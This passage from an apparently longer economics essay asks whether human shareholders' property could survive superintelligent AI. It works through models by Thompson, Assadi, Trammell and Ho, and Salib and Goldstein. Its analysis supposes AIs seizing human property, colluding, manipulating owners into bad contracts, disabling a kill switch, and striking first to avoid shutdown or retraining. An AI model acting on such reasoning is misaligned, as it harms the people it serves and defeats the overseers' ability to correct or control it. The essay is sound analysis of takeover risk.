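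They would also need a government willing to act for ordinary shareholders, and Dwarkesh's critic doubts they would have one. Governments have always needed people to produce most of the national income, and a state that drew its revenue from AI companies might lose interest in protecting its citizens. The critic also knows of few groups, if any, that kept their political power after losing all their economic power.

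Trammell and Ho are less pessimistic, noting that developed countries already make large payments to people whose labour the market values little, such as the elderly, and that these payments could continue. But today's taxpayers expect to grow old themselves, and they live and vote in the same country as the people they support. A self-interested AI might have neither reason to pay.

### Thompson's four cases

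In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Henry Thompson (2026) argues that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human at nearly every task, would often have reason not to take everything even if it gave no weight to human welfare. In his example, the AI needs zinc to make paperclips and can either buy it from the people who own it or steal it. Thompson works through four cases, and people are weaker in each than in the one before.

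In the first case, people can still punish the AI, for example by fining it or limiting its electricity and computing power. Suppose a theft of zinc costs them 10. If recovering the zinc and punishing the AI costs them 6, they will do it, and the AI, foreseeing this, buys the zinc. If doing so costs 15, they accept the loss and the AI steals. Small or well-hidden thefts can therefore go unpunished even when people are strong. This case is the closest of the four to ordinary investor protection, where theft through a land sale at a doubtful price may cost too much to prove.

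In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish, but it has equally strong rivals, and people can move some of their production to a rival's territory. If the AI takes everything this year, many producers leave and it gets little from then on. It might therefore prefer to take a moderate amount every year.

Let S be its gain from taking everything, T its yearly gain from taking part, and s its yearly gain in all the years after it has taken everything. Taking part for ever is worth T/(1 − δ), and taking everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI holds back if the first is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

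δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

If an AI controller takes everything this year (S) instead of its usual amount (T), it gains S − T. Its takings then drop from S to s in each later year. Holding back is at least as good for the AI when δ(S − s) ≥ S − T, where δ is the weight it gives next year's takings relative to this year's. With S = 100, T = 20 and s = 5, the AI gains 80 this year and its takings then drop by 95, so δ must be at least 80/95, or about 0.84.

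In the third case, people have nowhere to go because one AI dominates or the AIs collude. The same condition applies, but s is now low because people who lose everything stop producing much. Thompson takes this from Mancur Olson, who argued in 1993 that a ruler with a lasting hold over a population benefits from its prosperity and will tax it instead of plundering it. The AI might even commit to a fixed tax or a limit on its share so that people would produce more. The cement family had a similar reason to promise to leave the land alone.

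In the fourth case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so future output gives it no reason to hold back. People can respond by producing only what they need to live on. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance, because it cannot steal zinc that nobody has mined yet. Thompson adapts this from Peter Leeson's study of trade with bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule. Suppose buying zinc is worth 10 to the AI, and spending its time elsewhere is worth 8. It pays in advance if it values zinc delivered later at least 80% as much as zinc delivered now. Otherwise it leaves people alone, and they remain poor.

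Thompson concludes that complete predation can occur only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. But he allows that an AI that stops short of complete predation might still enslave people, and argues that a patient owner would feed them and give them medical care if that raised their output.

### How patient would the AI have to be?

The condition becomes much harder to meet when people produce less of what the AI wants. The last column of the table shows the highest yearly return on seized wealth at which the AI would still hold back. This return equals (T − s)/(S − T), the yearly gain from restraint divided by the extra amount available now.

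| Taking everything (S) | Taking part, each year (T) | Each year after taking everything (s) | Lowest δ | Highest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 5 | 0.84 | 18.8% |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | None | None |

When T is no larger than s, restraint brings the AI nothing in later years, so no amount of patience is enough.

Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be very patient, because it can keep backup copies of itself and has no natural lifespan. He warns that training AIs to care only about the short term, which some researchers have proposed as a safety measure, could encourage powerful ones to plunder.

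But a long-lived AI may still be impatient. If it could invest stolen resources and earn 30% a year, 100 today would be worth as much to it as 130 next year. Its effective discount factor would be 0.77, so it would take everything even in the first row of the table. Human output might also grow quickly, which would raise T over time, but the model holds T constant. Fear of replacement could make the AI impatient too. If a newer model had a 10% chance of displacing it each year, its discount factor could be no higher than 0.9, which is high enough for restraint in the first row but not the others.

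### Shareholders as a stock to take once

Outside the first case, people are safe in Thompson's model because they produce something the AI wants and would produce less of it after a theft. This reasoning applies to miners but not to people who only own shares in a mine that AIs run.

Suppose people own a data centre that earns 10 a year, and the AI that runs it diverts 4 of this to itself. If the AI seized the data centre, it would get 10 this year and every year after, because the machines would work just as well without their human owners. So S and s are both 10, T is 4, and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 6, which is false for every discount factor. Greater patience would not change this, because it would raise the value of getting 4 a year and the value of getting 10 a year in the same proportion.

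Other protections in the model fail for similar reasons. Unlike miners, who can take their labour to a rival AI, shareholders can leave only by selling their shares, and a buyer who expects a seizure will pay almost nothing. Shareholders also cannot hold out for payment in advance, because the data centre already exists. They are still protected only in the first case, where seizure brings a penalty larger than the gain. The AI would then hold back, however little its owners produced.

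Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI that has no use for anything people own. He thinks it would have little reason to steal, though it might harm people in other ways, such as by polluting their surroundings, and people might then pay it to stop. It is hard to see what they could pay with, since the AI would not accept something it didn't want and might simply take something it did. Shareholders would be in the most danger from an AI that needs no new money from people but still wants their land, electricity and computers.

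Trammell and Ho discuss an extreme remedy that would change this result, a "kill switch" that lets owners shut down or destroy their equipment. Suppose the owners would disable the data centre once the AI had seized it and collected one year's earnings. Then s falls from 10 to 0, and the AI holds back if 10δ ≥ 6, so a discount factor of 0.6 is enough. The switch lets owners stop production much as workers do when they strike. It would not stop the AI from diverting 4 a year, since owners who destroyed the data centre over that would lose the other 6. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that building such devices into important infrastructure would carry immense risks if done badly. A superintelligent AI might also find a way to disable the switch before seizing anything.

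### The reply from comparative advantage

Thompson responds to the worry that people would have nothing to offer by appealing to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The AI might be better than any person at making zinc, but its time might be worth more spent on something else, such as engineering for space travel.

Suppose an hour of the AI's computing time can produce either 20 kilograms of zinc or designs worth $100, and a miner can produce one kilogram of zinc an hour. If the AI makes the 20 kilograms itself, it gives up $100 worth of designs. It would therefore rather hire 20 miners for an hour, as long as each is paid less than $5.

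This depends on computing time being scarce. If the AI can add another hour of computing for $10, it can make the 20 kilograms for $10 and will pay each miner at most 50 cents. As computers and robots get cheaper, the wage keeps falling. Comparative advantage implies that there is a wage at which both sides gain from trade, but it may not be enough to live on.

People also use land and energy that the AI might want. If a miner's household used electricity worth more to the AI than the zinc the miner produced, the AI would gain by taking the electricity and losing the zinc. In the formula, s would then exceed T. Beren thinks AIs might eventually price people out of energy, although expanding elsewhere might be easier for them than competing with people for it.

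Even without these problems, comparative advantage would protect people as workers, but a shareholder who does no work has no labor to trade. Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes giving AIs basic legal rights, such as the right to make contracts, so that people and AIs can make a long series of small, profitable trades that both would lose by fighting. The proposal has a similar limitation, because it would keep the peace only while each side has something the other wants to buy.

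Guive Assadi, who also wants AIs to have property rights, tries to do without this assumption. In the interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan (2026) raised the difficulty that property rights are useful because they encourage people to work and invest, so AIs that did all the useful work would lose little by ignoring the rights of human owners. Assadi replied that AIs would still have reason to respect those rights because of their dealings with one another. He conceded that this would not restrain a single AI that could do everything it needed alone.

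## Would AIs respect human owners for the sake of their standing with one another?

Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* explains why AIs' dealings with one another might protect human owners, provided that AIs own property too. He wants future AIs with stable goals to have the right to earn wages, sign contracts and hold land, shares and bonds. They would then depend on the same legal system as human owners.

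### The fear of being next

AIs that own property benefit from a system that protects it. They can plan without guarding everything they have and trade with others who work and invest because they expect to keep the proceeds. If some AIs seized everything humans own, the others would learn that the strong may rob the weak. Newer AIs keep overtaking older ones, so an AI that is strong now can expect to be weak later, with savings that stronger AIs might want. An AI that foresees this has a reason not to join the seizure, even if it has no affection for people and no use for their work.

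Assadi compares people who own shares in an economy run by AIs to Alaskans, whose total wealth apart from federal property is about $1 trillion. The other 49 American states could change the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they could easily win a war. He thinks they don't take Alaskans' wealth mainly because everyone else's property would then seem less safe, and people would work and invest less. Filan doubted the comparison because Alaskans would fight back and other Americans can easily imagine themselves in their place. People who lived off their shares in an AI-run economy might have neither protection.

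Assadi cites Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and took grain from peasants, as evidence that insecure property is ruinous. He told Filan that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40%, and the population of Moscow and what is now St Petersburg by almost 60%. A world war and a civil war caused part of this collapse. The Bolsheviks also took from the people who grew the grain, whereas human owners in an economy run by AIs would produce nothing.

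Filan suggested that AIs could treat owners who produce something differently from owners who don't. Assadi replied that any AI that might one day become obsolete, or want to retire, would be worse off under that rule. Filan then supposed that the best AIs had nothing to fear and made up 60% of the workforce, with weaker AIs making up the rest. Assadi thought the best AIs might still leave humans alone, because otherwise the weaker ones would stop working or demand higher pay.

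The best AIs could respond by seizing the weaker ones' computers and running copies of themselves on them. A human conqueror cannot copy himself, so conquest may tempt AIs more. Assadi answered that weaker AIs could threaten to wreck their computers before they were seized, and that small, cheap AIs may always be better than large AIs for simple jobs.

### How much fear is enough?

Suppose each AI owns property that pays it 10 a year, starting next year, and has a discount factor of 0.95. It values this property at 190. If humans own half of everything and the AIs seize that half and divide it in proportion to what they already own, each AI's income doubles to 20 a year, worth 380. But if the seizure also creates a 4.8% chance each year that the AI will lose everything, the 20 a year is worth only 190 and the AI has gained nothing.

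| Humans' share of all property | Increase in each AI's property if AIs seize it | Extra yearly risk that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 4.8% |
| 20% | 25% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 0.26% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 0.05% |

The less humans own, the weaker the deterrent needed to protect their property. If AIs come to own nearly everything, as both Beren and Assadi expect, they would gain little by robbing people, and even a slight loss of confidence in property would outweigh that gain.

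However, an AI that robs the humans may not share the proceeds. Suppose 100 equally rich AIs own 95% of all property and one of them seizes the humans' 5%. Its property grows more than sixfold, so deterring it would take an extra yearly risk of about 21%, rather than 0.26%. General unease about property would not raise that AI's risk so much, but deliberate punishment by the other AIs might.

Filan worried about a chain reaction, in which one AI's theft gives the others less reason to respect property. He imagined that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of starting it. With 100 AIs acting independently, there would be a 39% chance that at least one did. Assadi found this somewhat concerning and suggested that AIs might police one another, since all would suffer if respect for property broke down. But policing takes effort, and each AI would prefer that another did it, just as small shareholders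 leave investigations to others.

### Three ways to leave humans out

AIs would have no reason to respect human property if they could easily switch to a system that protected only their own. Assadi considers three such systems and argues that AIs would find it hard or costly to adopt any of them.

A single superintelligent AI could own everything. Assadi concedes that his argument could not restrain such an AI, but he thinks this case is unlikely. It would probably require AIs to improve their own software faster and faster until one was far ahead. In a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, whether progress accelerates like this depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each improvement speeds up research enough to bring the next one sooner, and slows down if r is below 1.

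Assadi thinks r has recently been about equally likely to be above or below 1. But AI companies were also adding chips and data then, whereas an AI racing ahead on its own would have to use existing chips and generate its own data. He therefore puts the chance of such an explosion at 5% to 10%, though he admits estimates of r are extremely noisy. If there is no explosion, he expects AIs to be good at some jobs and bad at others for a long time, and to work alongside people under existing law before they surpass people at everything.

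AIs could instead protect the property only of those with superhuman skill at coordinating. If such AIs could cooperate perfectly, they would not need property rights. Assadi doubts that they could, because even perfectly rational parties hide information from one another and struggle to make binding promises. AIs could show each other their code, but nobody can yet read a neural network well enough to be sure what it will do. They could jointly build another AI to enforce an agreement, but one side might plant a hidden weakness in it. A gap in skill also doesn't have to lead to theft. Amazon doesn't take the cart of a man selling ice cream on a beach, though it coordinates its business far better than he does.

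The ice cream seller's safety is weaker evidence than Assadi suggests, because a government far stronger than Amazon protects both the seller and Amazon. AIs that had become more powerful than human governments would be more like the government than like Amazon. Assadi acknowledges that groups without a common legal system have treated each other worse. He considers the British conquest of Tasmania the most plausible case in which taking everything was profitable. The Tasmanians had been isolated for about 12,000 years, had lost much of their technology and had no leaders who could negotiate for them. But most conquerors took less, and some Indian royal houses kept lands through British rule until 1948. Assadi concludes that people will be safer if AIs develop gradually within human institutions than if a powerful society of AIs appears suddenly.

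The last possibility is that all AIs own property and no humans do. Assadi sees no reason for the line to fall there, since humans and AIs will work together in the same organisations and AIs will differ greatly from one another. He thinks denying AIs rights would make this line more natural. In 1804, for example, after the slave revolt in Haiti, the country's ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered all the French there killed. AIs that could own property would have less reason to see all humans as enemies.

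### Peace through trade

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, makes a similar proposal for different reasons. They start from today's law, which makes an AI the property of the company that built it. If an AI's goals differ from the company's, the company will want to shut it down or retrain it, and the police and courts will help. An AI that understands this has reason to strike first, which gives people who foresee it reason to strike before the AI does.

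They model this as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is the prisoners' dilemma again. Attacking brings AIs 1,000 instead of 0 if humans attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if they don't. The same is true for humans, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each.

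Giving AIs a right not to be deleted might help. Suppose humans can still make AIs work for them, but must treat them well enough that AIs get 1,500 by obeying and humans get 3,500. AIs then prefer obeying to fighting, which would bring them 1,000, and humans prefer 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving AIs alone. But the solution is fragile. If a one-sided attack brought 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans could not give AIs more than 1,000 and keep more than 3,000. AIs might also doubt that humans would keep this promise, because every improvement for AIs would leave humans with less.

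Trade can make both sides better off. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a buyer and a seller each get 3 if they exchange goods for money, and 1 if they don't. Without a court, a side that cheats gets 5 and leaves the other with 0, so both cheat and the deal never happens. If a court makes the cheater pay compensation, cheating yields only 2, so both sides keep their word.

People and AIs could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because after a breach nobody would be left to enforce it. But they could make many small deals that a war would end. Suppose peace also brings each side a gain from trade every year, starting next year. A surprise attack immediately brings 2,000 more than peace does. With a discount factor of 0.9, future trade is worth that much if it brings each side about 222 a year or more. However, an AI that expects humans to attack still does better by attacking,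 since it gets 1,000 instead of 0, so peace also requires each side to believe that the other wants it.

Legal rights would also make AIs easier to punish. An AI that owns nothing and expects its owner to shut it down has little to fear from a fine. If the AI running the cement company had its own savings, a court could take them when the AI sold the land too cheaply. This would help shareholders only while people could enforce the court's decision, as in the first of Thompson's four cases.

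Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of roughly human ability, with wide margins on either side. They accept that an AI powerful enough to overcome humanity reliably might not need anything from people or risk anything by attacking them. Assadi's argument is meant to hold even then, as long as there are many AIs. If both arguments are right, trade could keep the peace while AIs acquire property, and their interest in protecting that property could preserve the peace afterwards.

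Assadi also thinks that paying AIs would encourage companies to build trustworthy ones, since a company could recover the cost of training an AI only if the AI chose to hand over its wages. Filan objected that a company able to train such an AI could train it to do whatever people wanted, which would make property rights much less important. Assadi agreed that this would be true if companies could do it forever, but he expects the values of later AIs to drift.

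### Could AIs protect only one another?

Those who doubt that human fortunes will survive superintelligence argue that property rests on power. Powerful AIs might find it useful to respect one another's property, much as countries find international law useful, without including humans in the arrangement. They might ignore human property claims just as humans ignore dogs' territorial markings when buying and selling land.

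Assadi argues that humans differ from animals because animals can't understand an offer. People could pay ants to clean the insides of pipes if ants understood wages, and humans already understand property and trade. He thinks people would keep the kinds of property they understand even if AIs invented others that they didn't. The argument about weaker AIs applies here too, since an AI that couldn't follow the most advanced arrangements would have reason to worry about a rule that denied property to anyone who couldn't.

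Filan raised the harder case of pigs, which understand well enough that they don't want to die but are killed by humans anyway. By Assadi's reasoning, people should worry that this sets an example for AIs that may one day be stronger than they are. Assadi answered that pigs themselves don't observe any rule against killing, and that most people have never thought about how future AIs might treat them, whereas AIs will certainly know that stronger AIs may follow. But Filan thought that most people who work on the risks of AI are not vegetarians, even though they have thought a great deal about how AIs might treat them, so they seem not to believe that killing pigs affects this.

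In another of Assadi's examples, a broken promise did damage relations with others. The United States had made treaties with the Cherokees, who adopted modern farming and a government similar to the American one. Under President Andrew Jackson, it took their land anyway and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi argues that other tribes then found American offers harder to believe, which made later wars longer and costlier. But those tribes were in much the same position as the Cherokees, and Assadi doesn't claim that white farmers began to fear for their own land. Resemblance to the victim also mattered when the Russian state attacked Yukos, a transparent company. Share prices fell more at other transparent companies than at secretive ones.

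### Taking property without breaking the law

AIs might not need to break any rules to get what people own. A far more capable bargainer could persuade the owners to sign it away, and other AIs would have no reason to be alarmed by a valid contract. Minority investors have already signed away holdings to less capable bargainers, as when those in Yukos's subsidiaries accepted its share swap.

People could hire AIs to advise them, if they could find ones that would not collude with the other side. Weaker AIs might also want protection from stronger bargainers, and could support rules that cancelled deceptive contracts or required independent valuations. Such rules would also help the schoolteacher, but it is harder to forbid bargains that are merely unfavourable.

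Taking part of what people own may also cause less alarm than taking everything. Assadi described Thomas Jefferson's policy towards the tribes to Filan as a partly forced exchange of most of their land for ploughs or training in modern farming. He said the policy made economic sense, though he was not calling it just. An AI that diverted 5% of a company's profits each year through questionable pricing would be doing something milder, and other AIs might well ignore it.

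Assadi does not promise that human property would be safe. He puts the chance of a catastrophe such as human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5% to 10% if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. The future he describes still has wars and revolutions in which some people lose what they own.

### Would a theft from shareholders worry a lender?

Other AIs would punish an AI that robbed its human shareholders only if they saw the theft as a warning about how it might treat them. One group that deals with a company may not care how the company treats another. A bank whose loan is secured by a company's cement works has little reason to worry when the controlling family cheats the other shareholders. British banks' share prices did not fall when the victims of their misconduct were outsiders.

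How much other AIs learn from a theft depends on what kinds of AI exist. Suppose an AI runs a company, and the AIs that lend to it think there is a 50% chance that it is honest with everyone, a 25% chance that it cheats anyone it can, and a 25% chance that it cheats only humans. If it robs its human shareholders, the lenders learn that it is not honest with everyone. The two remaining possibilities were equally likely, so the lenders now think there is a 50% chance that it will cheat them. If they had started with a 2% chance that it cheats anyone it can and a 48% chance that it cheats only humans, they would now put their chance of being cheated at 4%.

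Robbing people could become safer for AIs as it became more common. If many AIs robbed humans and dealt honestly with one another, they would learn very little about a thief from each new theft. Early thefts would matter most to a thief's reputation, because other AIs would not yet know whether the thief would stop at humans.

Lenders also need to see what the controller has done. AIs could be much better at this than human investors, since an AI that examined every sale and valuation might notice that the company had sold land worth 100 for 60. But it would need access to the records, and a secured lender might not bother to look.

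The surest way to make AIs care about human shareholders may be to have both own the same class of shares. Suppose AIs hold half of the minority shares in the cement company, and a controller with a 30% stake sells the land cheaply to its own firm. The human investors lose 14 and so do the AI investors, who have their own reason to object. An AI controller could not dilute one group's shares without diluting the other's, and a court that ignored the humans' complaint would set a precedent against the AIs.

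But the controller gains 28 from this sale, so it could secretly pay the AI investors 14 to cover their loss and still gain 14. Faccio and colleagues' findings from Asia suggest that other large shareholders may accept such bargains. The schoolteacher would be safer if such payments were hard to hide, or if the AIs' shares were spread among so many owners that the controller could not pay them all.
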